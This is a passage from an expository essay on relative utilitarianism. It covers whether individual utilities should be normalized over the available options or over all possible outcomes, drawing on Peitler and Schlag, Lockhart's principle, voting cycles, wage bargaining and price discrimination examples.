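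The second theorem assumes full menu independence and the weakened form of Arrow's independence. The only rule that satisfies its conditions is setting-contingent utilitarianism, which is relative utilitarianism with *A*, the set of all possible alternatives, as the normalizing set.

Every axiom is needed. Without strong Pareto, the planner could be indifferent about everything, and without anonymity, the planner could always count Ana's normalized utilities twice. Dropping Arrow's independence from the first theorem would also allow normalizing over all possible alternatives, and dropping menu independence from the second would also allow normalizing over the menu.

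Dropping the requirement that the planner rank lotteries rationally admits the relative egalitarian rule, which Yves Sprumont proposed in 2013. This rule uses zero-one utilities but ranks options by the lowest utility they give anyone. If two options tie on the lowest utility, the rule compares the second-lowest, and so on. The comparability conditions therefore determine the scale, and the rationality requirement leads to adding the utilities.

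The size condition can't be relaxed much. With four possible alternatives, two could be Ana's unique favourite and unique worst, and the other two Ben's favourite and worst. No option would then be comparable to the others. When all four are on the menu, the weakened conditions would not apply, and the planner could give Ana and Ben unequal weights without breaking any axiom. Peitler and Schlag show that such exceptions exist whenever there are fewer than 2*n* + 1 alternatives. For two people, the theorems therefore fail with four alternatives or fewer and hold with eight or more. These results don't settle the cases of five to seven.

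### How the proof works

Harsanyi's theorem supplies the first part of the proof. (Later authors repaired a mistake in his original argument.) Suppose everyone finds a coin toss between *a* and *b* exactly as good as a coin toss between *c* and *d*. Strong Pareto then requires the planner to find them equally good too. So for each person and for the planner, the utility of *d* must equal the utility of *a* plus the utility of *b* minus the utility of *c*. Constraints of this kind force the planner's utility to be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

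Polar options determine the weights. An option is polar if it is best for one person and worst for everyone else. Suppose there is a concert that Ana likes as much as the beach and Ben dislikes as much as the cinema, and a football match that Ben likes, and Ana dislikes, as much as the museum. Their normalized utilities are as follows.

| | Museum | Cinema | Beach | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
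| Ana | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the planner multiplies Ana's row by one weight and Ben's by another before adding, the concert's total is Ana's weight and the match's total is Ben's. So the weights are equal if and only if the planner is indifferent between the concert and the match.

On a menu with only these two options, indifference seems the obvious answer because Ana and Ben are in mirror-image positions. Anonymity alone doesn't guarantee it, since it lets us swap the people but not the options. A planner who favors concerts would still satisfy anonymity. One could add neutrality, an axiom which says that the labels of options make no difference, but Peitler and Schlag derive the part of it they need from the other axioms, using duplicates.

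1. Suppose the planner ranks the concert at least as high as the match. Swap Ana's and Ben's preferences, so that she now loves the match and he loves the concert. By anonymity, the concert still ranks at least as high.
2. Take two options outside the menu. Arrow's independence lets us assume that Ana and Ben regard one as a duplicate of the concert and the other as a duplicate of the match. Add both to the menu. They are comparable, so the old ranking stands, and by strong Pareto each duplicate ties with its original. The concert's duplicate thus ranks at least as high as the match's.
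3. Remove the originals, which are comparable to the duplicates. Now that they are outside the menu, Arrow's independence lets us change how people feel about them. Let both people regard the real concert as equal to the match's duplicate, and the real match as equal to the concert's duplicate.
4. Put the originals back. The real match ties with the concert's duplicate and the real concert with the match's duplicate, so the match ranks at least as high as the concert. Ana once again loves the concert and Ben the match, exactly as at the start.

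If the concert ranks at least as high as the match, then the match ranks at least as high as the concert. The planner must be indifferent between the two.

Now suppose the museum, cinema and beach are added to the menu of polar options. All three are comparable to the polar options, so the concert and the match still tie, and the two weights must be equal. The weights remain valid if the concert and the match are then removed, because both are comparable to the three outings. There may be no such concert or match, but this is irrelevant under Arrow's independence, because the ranking of the three outings can't depend on how people feel about options that aren't on the menu.

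The second theorem uses almost the same argument. When every possible alternative is on the menu, both rules give the same ranking, because *M* and *A* are then the same set. Menu independence extends that ranking to every smaller menu.

### Redundant options and related axioms

Other derivations of relative utilitarianism exempt fewer options. An option is redundant if there is one lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. An outing worth 6 to Ana and 130 to Ben is redundant, since both find it as good as a coin toss between the museum and the beach. The picnic isn't redundant, because it is worth 0.875 to each person, a total of 1.75. A lottery's total is an average of the totals of its outings, so it can't exceed the beach's 1.5, the highest among the original outings.

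Dhillon and Mertens base their main axiom on redundancy. They describe their change to Arrow's condition as chiefly removing the requirement that social preferences ignore differences in intensity. In Peitler's formulation, the axiom says that if all the options outside the menu are redundant, and remain so after people change their minds about them, the ranking of the menu must stay the same. Like Arrow, Dhillon and Mertens assume menu independence implicitly, and they arrive at the same rule as in Peitler and Schlag's second theorem.

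Their axiom is weaker than the weakened Arrow condition of that theorem, because every redundant option is comparable but not every comparable option is redundant. Peitler shows that it is too weak to replace that condition. His counterexample, adapted from Sprumont, is a rule that, for each lottery, adds 1 to each person's normalized utility and multiplies the results. The rule then finds the lottery with the highest product and sets each person's weight to 1 plus their normalized utility from that lottery.

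When the concert and the match are the only options, a coin toss between them gives the highest product, 1.5 × 1.5, so the weights are equal. Adding a boat trip worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben raises the highest product to 1.9 × 1.6, and Ana now gets more weight than Ben, although nobody's range has changed. A redundant option cannot have this effect, because some lottery over the other options already gives the same product. The rule therefore satisfies rationality, strong Pareto, anonymity, menu independence and the redundancy axiom, but it isn't relative utilitarianism.

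Dhillon and Mertens therefore need further axioms. Börgers and Choo describe these as a very weak monotonicity condition and an intricate form of continuity. Continuity roughly means that small changes in preferences shouldn't change the social ranking abruptly. A simple form of it wouldn't work, because Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no continuous rule can both treat people anonymously and respect unanimity. Without any continuity axiom, a person's weight could depend on how many others share the same preferences.

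According to Peitler and Schlag, Dhillon and Mertens aim to find the weakest axioms that still single out the rule, whereas Peitler and Schlag aim to find the strongest axioms that don't contradict each other. The second approach suits the question of the normalizing set better, because it shows how little of Arrow's framework one has to give up and which part of it leads to which set.

Börgers and Choo use an "invariance" axiom, also about redundant options. It requires that if people change their minds only about redundant options, the planner keeps trading off one person's chance of getting their best option against another's at the same rate. They stress that this is much weaker than Arrow's condition, which treats every other option as irrelevant to the comparison of two. Their result requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people, so three people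 would need at least 19 alternatives instead of 10. They present the axioms as a description of a planner's choices and take no position on whether a planner ought to follow them.

Dhillon's *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism* had earlier combined a weak form of Arrow's independence with anonymity and an extension of the Pareto condition to groups of different sizes. Börgers and Choo found errors in the statement and proof of its main result, and they don't know whether these errors can be fixed. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a similar axiom, "independence of redundant acts", for groups whose members also disagree about probabilities. Its proof uses the axiom to show that a person's weight can't depend on what that person wants.

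Sprumont's "independence of inessential expansions" is closer to Peitler and Schlag's approach. In the early version of their paper, they call it equivalent to their weakened menu independence. Sprumont presented it as a practical convenience, but they see it as the closest one can get to full menu independence, because they consider an option irrelevant if it leaves everyone's best and worst attainable results unchanged.

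Karni and Weymark (2024) avoid comparisons between different sets of preferences. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite and equally strong preferences over them and everyone else is indifferent. Equal weights therefore don't require any independence condition. But preferences can be called equally strong only once each person's endpoints are fixed, so this approach takes the normalizing set as given, while Peitler and Schlag's axioms select it.

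### Does measuring strength require violating Arrow's condition?

Dhillon and Mertens's abstract opens with a quotation about needing other alternatives to compare the strength of two people's preferences. The quotation is also a defence of giving up Arrow's independence. If meaningful comparisons between people have to rest on people's own preferences, then "the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives must be violated".

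The argument succeeds against the pairwise condition, which forbids the planner from considering any third option. Whether it succeeds against Arrow's independence depends on whether the other alternatives are on the menu. The cinema is on the menu, so menu-based normalization can use Ana's and Ben's comparisons of it with the beach and the museum without violating Arrow's independence.

The argument is strongest when the menu contains only two options. Menu-based normalization then reduces to majority voting, so strength of preference can count only if the planner also considers options outside the menu. A defender of Arrow's independence has to accept that it doesn't count in two-option decisions. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject Arrow's independence, but the argument gives no basis for choosing which outside options to use.

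A fixed reference set is one possible answer, though neither of Peitler and Schlag's theorems leads to it. Suppose Lisbon is on the January list and Ben could imagine far better holidays that aren't on it. Lisbon is then comparable to the other possible outcomes, but his change of mind about it still alters the weights, so even the weakened form of Arrow's independence fails. Neutrality, which both of Peitler and Schlag's rules satisfy, fails too, because the list singles out certain options by name.

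Gonczarowski and Segev propose taking the endpoints only from undominated options on the menu. This preserves Arrow's independence but violates even the weakened form of menu independence, because the fifth office site changed the order of the others even though it was within everyone's range.

| Normalizing set | Menu independence | Arrow's independence | Pairwise condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu | Fails | Holds | Fails |
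| Undominated options on the menu | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Every possible outcome | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| All lotteries over possible outcomes | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A fixed reference set | Holds | Fails | Fails |

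## The case for using only the feasible options

Normalizing over the menu keeps Arrow's independence and gives up menu independence. Peitler and Schlag's first theorem shows that this position is consistent, but not that the resulting weights are fair. The argument for their fairness is that people have claims only on what they could actually get. On Saturday, the most anyone can do for Ana is take her to the beach, and the least is take her to the museum. Giving her 1 for the beach and 0 for the museum, and scoring Ben's best and worst options the same way, gives them equal claims in this decision. Lisbon gives her no claim, since nobody is in a position to grant or refuse it.

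Ana and Ben also have the information they need, because they only have to compare three outings. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for a scale that covers all decisions, but concedes that people often couldn't apply it. To use such a scale, Ana and Ben would have to know roughly where each outing lies among all the options they could ever face.

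### The last apple

Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Amartya Sen to show that it can be reasonable to rank two options differently depending on what else is available. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and would rather take nothing than take it. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. The second apple, which she wouldn't take, reverses her ranking of the other two options. They suggest that our sense of what is fair to a group might similarly depend on the available options.

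One can reply that the guest's options have changed. Taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, while taking one of two doesn't. If we describe the options this way, her preferences are the same on every menu. This reply is harder to make about the office sites. Site *y* has the same rent and commute whether or not *z* is on the list, and Ann, Ben and Cal value it as before. If they minded getting *y* when *z* was available, their utilities for *y* should have changed.

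Peitler and Schlag's own model also can't represent the guest, because it gives each person a single ranking and lets only the planner's ranking vary with the menu. The apple example thus supports menu dependence when the other options affect what choosing a given option means. A defender of menu-based weights needs a case in which the other options matter even though nobody's preferences have changed.

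### Bargaining over a wage

Wage bargaining may be such a case. Peitler and Schlag consider a worker and an employer who each fall back on an outside option if they can't agree. The menu consists of disagreement and every wage that both find at least as good as disagreement. If the lowest such wage is labeled 0 and the highest 1, a wage of *p* in their example is worth 1 − *p* to the employer and *p*<sup>2/5</sup> to the worker, who therefore cares less about each further increase. Both utilities already run from 0 to 1.

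They compare relative utilitarianism with two well-known solutions to the bargaining problem. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two utilities, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution makes the two normalized utilities equal at the highest possible level.

| Rule | Wage | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Highest product (Nash) | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
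| Equal utilities (Kalai and Smorodinsky) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The sum favours the employer here because, starting from equal utilities, a small wage cut costs the worker less than it gains the employer.

Now suppose the worker gets another job offer that he finds as good as a wage of 0.1 from this employer. Wages below 0.1 are no longer feasible because he would refuse them. His utility range shrinks from 1 to about 0.6, while the employer's shrinks only to 0.9. The wage with the highest total normalized utility rises from 0.22 to 0.42, even though he already preferred 0.22 to the other offer.

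According to Peitler and Schlag, one should relax menu independence whenever outside options play a role, as in bargaining. The worker can now walk away on better terms, and on this view a settlement that ignored this would be unfair to him. But a worker nobody else wants to hire gets about half the wage for the same job. Menu-based weights reflect the parties' bargaining power, so they will seem fair only to someone who thinks a fair wage should depend on that power.

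Peitler and Schlag also argue that the two rival solutions are irrational. Suppose the worker's utility is *p*. Both rivals then recommend giving each side 0.5, for instance by tossing a coin between a wage of 0 and a wage of 1. But neither wage is itself a solution, so the planner would have to prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions rule out. Relative utilitarianism avoids this because every wage gives a total utility of 1. However, this also makes the planner indifferent between splitting the gains equally and giving them all to the employer.

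As in the earlier wage example, the worker can also lose out when the possible agreements expand in his favour. This violates Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom. Suppose the parties can choose an agreement worth 0.9 to the worker and 0.5 to the employer, one worth 1 to the worker and 0 to the employer, one worth 0 to the worker and 1 to the employer, or any lottery over these. The first is chosen because it has the highest total, 1.4. Then an agreement worth 0.8 to each becomes available. This expands the options in the worker's favour, because giving the employer 0.8 would previously have left the worker with at most 0.36. But the new agreement now has the highest total, 1.6, so it is chosen and the worker drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

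This objection to normalizing over the menu is weaker than it seems. The new agreement lies within both parties' utility ranges, so adding it changes nobody's weight. The worker loses because the rule adds up utilities, which it does whatever set is used to normalize them.

### Lockhart's principle

Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories uses the menu in the same way, with moral theories in place of people. The only other difference is that if a theory rates all the actions equally, Lockhart gives them all 1 instead of 0, which doesn't affect the ranking.

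An example from MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, shows how well using only the feasible options can work, although he uses it to argue that moral uncertainty should affect our decisions at all. A doctor has one vial of a drug and three patients, a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. Splitting it would cure Greg almost completely and the chimpanzees partially. The doctor thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count as much as human welfare or not at all. If it doesn't count, curing Greg is worth 100, splitting the drug 99 and curing the chimpanzees 0. If it counts as much, curing the chimpanzees is worth 200, splitting the drug 199 and curing Greg far less.

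Splitting gets a normalized score of at least 0.99 on either view. Each of the other options gets 1 on one view and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.5. The doctor can reach the sensible answer without knowing how the two views' units compare.

The principle also limits the influence of extreme theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who is almost certain of utilitarianism but gives a one-in-a-million chance to the view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If a life has the same value under both theories, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions. On Lockhart's scale, the difference between lying and telling the truth can't exceed 1 under either theory, so the extreme view can contribute at most a millionth to the comparison.

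The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has criticized the principle several times, and some of his objections apply to zero-one normalization with any normalizing set. He asks why one should equalize the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, he adds that the principle imposes a comparison on the theories from outside instead of finding out how they actually compare. What we ought to do would then depend partly on which method we happened to choose. He also denies that one can be fair or unfair to a moral theory. This last objection doesn't carry over to social choice, since one can be unfair to Ana or Ben. The appeal to equal claims is therefore stronger for people than for theories.

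His other objections concern the option set. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that the ranking of two actions depends on which other actions are available. Earlier, in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Sepielli (2006) objected to treating theories equally in situations where they have different amounts at stake. The most damaging objection, as reported by Tarsney in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, is that the principle compares the same two theories differently in different situations, so it can require people to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory they find at all plausible.

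### Cycles

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that normalizing within each decision can lead to cycles. They consider three moral theories, R, S and T, that rate three options as follows.

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other. R and T rank B higher, so B gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and beats A, which gets 0.3. If only B and C are available, R and S rank C higher, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If only A and C are available, S and T rank A higher, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

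The cycle arises because, when there are only two options, menu-based normalization reduces to majority voting, with votes weighted by credence. It is the paradox of majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, and the pairwise votes on the office sites formed the same kind of cycle. The proof applies to every method that rescales theories separately in each decision by a statistical property such as the range or the variance. Replacing the range with another such property therefore doesn't help as long as the normalizing set is the menu.

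A defender can reply that the three verdicts don't contradict one another, because each is about a different menu. If all three options are available, the totals are 0.45 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C, which is a consistent ranking. Someone who believes that the available options affect what is fair already accepts that A can beat C on one menu and lose to it on another. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord regard the cycle as a reason to reject such methods, though not necessarily a decisive one.

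This reply works for a single decision, but it can lead to a loss over a series of decisions. Suppose someone has C and can pay a small fee to switch to A. A wins when these are the only two options, so they pay. B likewise beats A, and C beats B, so they pay to switch twice more. They end up with C again but have paid three fees, which is worse according to R, S and T alike. Philosophers call such a sequence a value pump and disagree about how much it proves. The person can avoid the loss by foreseeing all three offers and treating them as one decision, because keeping C for free then scores higher than getting it back after paying three fees. So whether the cycle does any harm depends on which choices are treated as a single decision.

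### When one side has more at stake

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to decide whether to keep peanuts in the office kitchen. Ann and Cal mildly enjoy them, and Ben has an allergy that could kill him. If everybody cares only about the effects on themselves, peanuts get 1 from Ann, 1 from Cal and 0 from Ben, so they win by 2 to 1. Each person's range is 1 by definition, so Ben's interest in avoiding a fatal reaction gets the same weight as Ann's mild enjoyment of peanuts.

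The outcome would be different if the options also included closing the kitchen. Suppose Ann and Cal value closing it at 0, a kitchen without peanuts at 95, and a kitchen with peanuts at 100. Banning peanuts then scores 0.95 for each of them and 1 for Ben, who likes that option best, for a total of 2.9. Allowing peanuts still scores 2, so Ben's safety would depend on whether somebody had thought of closing the kitchen.

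One response is to deny that we can tell which theory has more at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses a choice between going up, which is worth 5 on one theory and 1 on another, and going down, which is worth 4 on both. Someone with slightly more credence in the first theory will go up if they follow Lockhart. The usual objection is that only 1 unit is at stake on the first theory, while 3 are at stake on the second. But this assumes that the units are the same size, and theories typically don't specify how their units compare. Gustafsson makes this point in defence of following whichever theory one finds most credible, which gives the same answer as Lockhart's principle when there are two theories and two options.

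The response is harder to accept when the parties are Ann and Ben, since hardly anyone doubts that Ben's life matters more than Ann's snack. But even a complete sceptic about comparisons between people has to account for Ben's comparisons between his own decisions. He would gladly lose every future vote about snacks to win this one. His von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities contain this information, but menu-based normalization discards it by giving his utilities a range of 1 in both decisions. The objection therefore doesn't depend on a common unit for different people.

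### What counts as one decision

How much is lost depends on how the group divides up its decisions. Ann, Ben and Cal are considering three more proposals: allowing dogs, playing music and turning down the heating. Ann is allergic to dogs, Ben can't work with music on, and Cal gets cold easily. Each proposal is worth 1 to the two people who like it and −3 to the third, and each person's utilities for the three proposals add up.

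If the group votes on dogs alone, Ann's range is 3 and the others' ranges are 1, so she gets a third of the weight each of them gets because she has more at stake. Dogs win by 2 to 1, and so do music and the lower heating. Everyone gains 2 in total from the two proposals they like and loses 3 from the one they hate, so all three people are worse off than if they had rejected every proposal.

Now suppose they treat the three proposals as one decision, with eight possible combinations. Ann's best combination is music and lower heating without dogs, worth 2 to her, and her worst is dogs alone, worth −3. Her range is 5, and Ben and Cal also have ranges of 5.

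| Proposals adopted | Normalized total |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Any one | 1.6 |
| Any two | 1.4 |
| All three | 1.2 |

Rejecting every proposal wins. Taking the decisions together has the same effect as giving everyone one point to divide among the proposals according to how much each matters to them. Ann puts 0.6 of her point against the proposal on dogs, and Ben and Cal each put 0.2 in favour, so it fails. People still have equal claims, but they can now use most of their claim where they have most at stake.

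The example has the same structure as the charge Tarsney reports. It also shows that whoever sets the agenda can influence the result by splitting or combining questions, as well as by adding or removing options.

Gustafsson presents a similar problem for a person whose beliefs are about to change. The person thinks two theories are equally likely, but will soon read an argument that raises the probability of one of them to, say, 60%. The person will then have to choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 according to the favoured theory and 1 according to the other. On Lockhart's scale, the partisan option has an expected value of 0.6 and the safe option 0.4, whichever theory the argument favours.

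But before the person has read the argument, there is a 60% chance that it will favour whichever theory is true. Always choosing the partisan option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to either theory, while always playing safe has a value of 4. Choosing case by case is thus worse according to both theories. Normalizing over whole plans avoids this mistake, since always playing safe then scores 0.67, the two mixed plans score 0.5, and always being partisan scores 0.33.

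One way to settle what counts as one decision is to use MacAskill's definition of a decision situation, which consists of a decision-maker, a time, the options the decision-maker has the power to bring about at that time, the theories under consideration, and the credence in each. If the firm settles dogs, music and heating in one meeting, its options are the eight combinations. If it votes on them a week apart, there seem to be three decisions, unless the firm can bind itself in the first week to what it will do later. So whether Ann has to share her office with a dog could depend on when the firm votes and whether it can bind itself in advance, neither of which seems relevant to how strong her claim is.

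The defender can require people to combine all the decisions they can foresee. This handles the cases of dogs, music and heating, but it's hard to find a principled place to stop. A firm that expects to exist for twenty years can foresee many votes. As it looks further ahead, its normalizing set comes closer to covering everything it could ever decide, and the firm loses the advantage of having to consider only the options at hand.

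### A rule that people can apply

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord don't consider this advantage a sufficient reason to normalize within each decision. They are looking for a criterion of rightness, which determines what would be correct, and such a criterion can hold even if nobody can apply it. They treat which rule people should try to follow as a separate question.

This answer suits someone who believes there are facts about how theories or people compare. But Ann, Ben and Cal may only want a convention for reaching decisions, and a scale they can't fill in is no use for that. If normalizing over the menu were the only method they could apply, that would be a good reason to accept some cycles and odd weights.

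The menu isn't the only option set that is easy to use, though. Grouping a few related votes takes little extra work when their effects add up, because each person only has to divide one point among the proposals. The group could also agree on a list of reference outcomes in advance and reuse it. Ease of use is also a poor defence in the cases where the menu does worst. Counting the votes on peanuts is easy, but Ben needs a rule that takes account of what peanuts could do to him. The menu is easier to defend for a wage negotiation between two people who are unlikely to deal with each other again, since they would have no later decisions in which to make up for a loss.

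## The case for using every possible outcome

If the normalizing set contains every possible outcome, the vote on peanuts has a different result. Ann's death is then one of her endpoints, just as Ben's is one of his, even though nothing in the office kitchen threatens her. Suppose each of the three has a utility range of 1,000, peanuts are worth 1 each to Ann and Cal, and the risk to Ben lowers his utility by 100. After normalization, allowing peanuts adds 0.001 each for Ann and Cal and subtracts 0.1 for Ben, so the proposal fails whether or not anyone has thought of closing the kitchen.

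Each person's weight now stays the same from one decision to the next. Cycles can't arise, because a fixed weighted sum puts all options in a single order. Some decisions can also matter more to one person than to another. The way the firm divides up its agenda no longer affects the result. Each of the proposals on dogs, music and heating is worth 1 to two people and −3 to the third. With equal ranges, each proposal has a negative total and fails, whether the firm votes on it separately or together with the others.

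Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over every possible outcome in policymaking, partly because policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and ought to decide them consistently. Their second theorem supports the same choice. However, normalizing this way violates Arrow's independence condition, because people's feelings about outcomes that nobody has proposed can affect the result. Anyone who defends it has to explain why those feelings are relevant.

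### What unavailable options reveal

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines choosing between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer *x* and the fifth prefers *y*, so he leans towards *x*. Then a messenger tells him that each of the first four would get 1,000 toys under *y* and 1,001 under *x*. He also learns that the fifth child is mortally ill, and that only *y* includes the treatment that would save her. Pearce immediately switches to *y*, although no child's ranking has changed.

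When utilities are normalized over the menu, *x* wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag therefore add four outcomes that aren't available but could be in a different situation. In *z*<sub>1</sub>, the first child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. In *z*<sub>2</sub>, *z*<sub>3</sub> and *z*<sub>4</sub>, the child who dies is instead the second, third and fourth, respectively. Let *e* be the difference one extra toy makes on a child's normalized scale, assumed for simplicity to be the same for all five children.

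| | *x* | *y* | *z*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 1 | 1 − *e* | 0 |
| Children 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 1 − *e* | 1 |
| Child 5 | 0 | 1 − *e* | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 − 5*e* | 4 |

The other three added outcomes also total 4, so *y* wins if *e* is less than one fifth. *e* equals the risk of death a child would accept to get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child therefore gets her treatment unless the children would accept a 20% risk of dying for one more toy.

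This works only if the set contains all four added deaths. If it leaves out *z*<sub>4</sub>, the fourth child's worst outcome is having only 1,000 toys, which then scores 0. The total for *y* drops to 4 − 4*e*, just below the 4 points for *x*, so the fifth child dies. This is a good argument for including every possible outcome instead of adding a few vivid ones, since a person whose disasters are missing from the set gets far too much weight.

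Pearce considers the objection that the messenger told him about the options and not about the children's preferences. He agrees, but says the news matters because it changes his guess about what each option would be like for each child. He also offers a second version in which the messenger reports only the children's reactions. The first four barely cared and wanted to go back to playing, while the fifth would fall into a crisis and probably never recover. Pearce again becomes more inclined to choose *y*.

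Pearce makes a similar point about an argument of Arrow's. Arrow thought that if a candidate dies after an election, one should strike the name from every ballot and count what remains. Pearce replies that the ballots still contain information about how voters compared the dead candidate with the living ones, and that a sensible observer would use it. One could likewise argue that we should still consider how much Ana and Ben would each like to go to Lisbon, even though they can't go there on Saturday.

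However, using this information doesn't require normalizing. Pearce mentions the judgement of Solomon, an example Piotr Dworczak suggested to him. Two women claim the same baby, and the king proposes to cut it in half. The first woman would rather give the baby up than have it cut, and the second has the opposite preference. Solomon gives the baby to the first woman. Under zero-one normalization over the three options, the second would get it, because both women assign 1 to getting the baby themselves, but the first assigns more than 0 to the second getting it, while the second assigns 0 to the first getting it.

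Solomon uses the rankings as evidence of who the mother is, but normalization uses them only to set a scale. Pearce's reasoning is closer to Solomon's. He notes that the fifth child might be so depressed that she barely prefers life to death, and though he thinks this unlikely, he would want to take it into account. Normalization would stretch her weak preferences to the full scale anyway. Pearce's examples are a strong reason to look beyond the menu, but giving everyone an equal range needs a separate defence, such as the appeal to fairness.

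### A market with two prices

Peitler and Schlag apply the rule to a seller with no competitors and two groups of customers. At a price of *p* dollars, the price-sensitive group buys 2,000 − 50*p* units and the other group buys 7,000 − 100*p*. The product costs nothing to make. The seller charges the price-sensitive group $20 and the other group $35 if the law allows price discrimination, and charges everyone $30 if it doesn't.

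Economists usually judge such a law by consumer surplus, the most that buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay. The two groups' total surplus is $71,250 with price discrimination and $82,500 with a uniform price, so by this measure the government should ban price discrimination.

To normalize, Peitler and Schlag treat every pair of prices at or above the cost of production as possible. Each group's best price is then zero, which would give the price-sensitive group a surplus of $40,000 and the other group $245,000. Each group's worst price is any price so high that the group buys nothing and gets no surplus.

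| | Price discrimination | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of price-sensitive group | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Surplus of other group | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Normalized utility, price-sensitive group | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Normalized utility, other group | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Both groups start at 0.25 because, with straight demand curves and no production costs, the most profitable price is half the price at which a group stops buying. This leaves the group a quarter of the surplus it would have if the product were free. A uniform price lowers each price-sensitive customer's utility by about 0.19 and raises each other customer's by about 0.08. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore favours allowing price discrimination.

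The two measures disagree because consumer surplus counts a dollar equally whoever gets it. With equal groups, normalization gives a dollar of surplus about six times as much weight when it goes to the price-sensitive group, since that group's range is about a sixth of the other's. The usual argument for counting dollars equally is that the winners could compensate the losers. Under a uniform price, the other group could pay the price-sensitive group between $7,500 and $18,750 and leave both better off than under price discrimination. If the payment were part of the law, relative utilitarianism would favour the uniform price too, because everyone would prefer it. Peitler and Schlag object that governments typically don't arrange such payments.

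They also show that consumer surplus depends on which good serves as the unit. Suppose one policy gives Ana a concert ticket, which she values at $3, and another gives Ben $2. Ana's gain is larger in dollars. But if Ben values each dollar as much as two tickets, his gain is worth four tickets and Ana's is worth one, so his is larger in tickets. Normalized utilities don't change when the unit changes from dollars to tickets.

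With the same demand curves, the total of normalized utilities is higher under a uniform price if price-sensitive customers make up less than about 29% of all customers. Normalizing over only the two policies would amount to a majority vote, so the threshold would be 50%. Consumer surplus has no such threshold because it depends on the demand curves, not on how many customers each curve represents.

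All these results depend on which prices count as possible. If no price below $10 were possible, the price-sensitive group's range would fall to $22,500 and the other group's to $180,000, and the threshold would drop from 29% to 24%. In an early version of the paper, Peitler and Schlag justify their choice by assuming that the planner can affect only the pricing scheme and can't directly decide who gets which goods.

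Suppose the government could also pay each group a rebate of up to $200,000. The ranges become $240,000 and $445,000. A uniform price then lowers each price-sensitive customer's normalized utility by 0.031 and raises each other customer's by 0.042. With equal groups, the government should therefore ban price discrimination after all, even if it does not intend to pay a rebate. As the largest possible rebate grows, the ratio between the ranges approaches 1, and with equal groups the ranking comes to match that of consumer surplus.

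Peitler and Schlag recommend choosing only between the menu and all possible alternatives, to stop planners from tailoring the context to the result they prefer. But the rebate example still leaves a planner plenty of room for tailoring. A defender can say that whether the government is able to pay rebates is a question of fact that others can check, while the planner decides which outcomes count as "relevant". This is a real advantage, though a parliament that can change the law can also change whether the government is able to pay rebates.

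### Extremes or expected range

There are two ways to spell out the idea of a scale that covers all decisions. The simpler one uses the best and worst of all conceivable options. Sepielli suggested this as a variant of Lockhart's principle, without endorsing it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer another version in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They consider all the sets of options a decision-maker might face, find the range within each, and average these ranges according to how probable each set is. Applied to people, this replaces person *i*'s range with

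$$\bar r_i = \sum_M P(M)\left(\max_{x \in M} u_i(x) - \min_{x \in M} u_i(x)\right)$$

where *P*(*M*) is the probability of facing the menu *M*. A person's weight is one divided by this expected range, so it is still the same in every decision.

Suppose 99 in 100 of the decisions Ann and Ben might face are about ordinary snacks, and each of them has a range of 1 in those decisions. The remaining one is about peanuts, and this time the reaction would certainly kill Ben. In that decision, Ann has a range of 1 and Ben has a range of 1,000. Ann's expected range is 1, and Ben's is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The table compares how much each of them has at stake after normalization, assuming their ranges over all conceivable options are equal.

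| Ranges taken from | Snacks (Ann : Ben) | Peanuts (Ann : Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| The menu | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| All conceivable options | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1,000 |
| Expected range | 11 : 1 | 1 : 91 |

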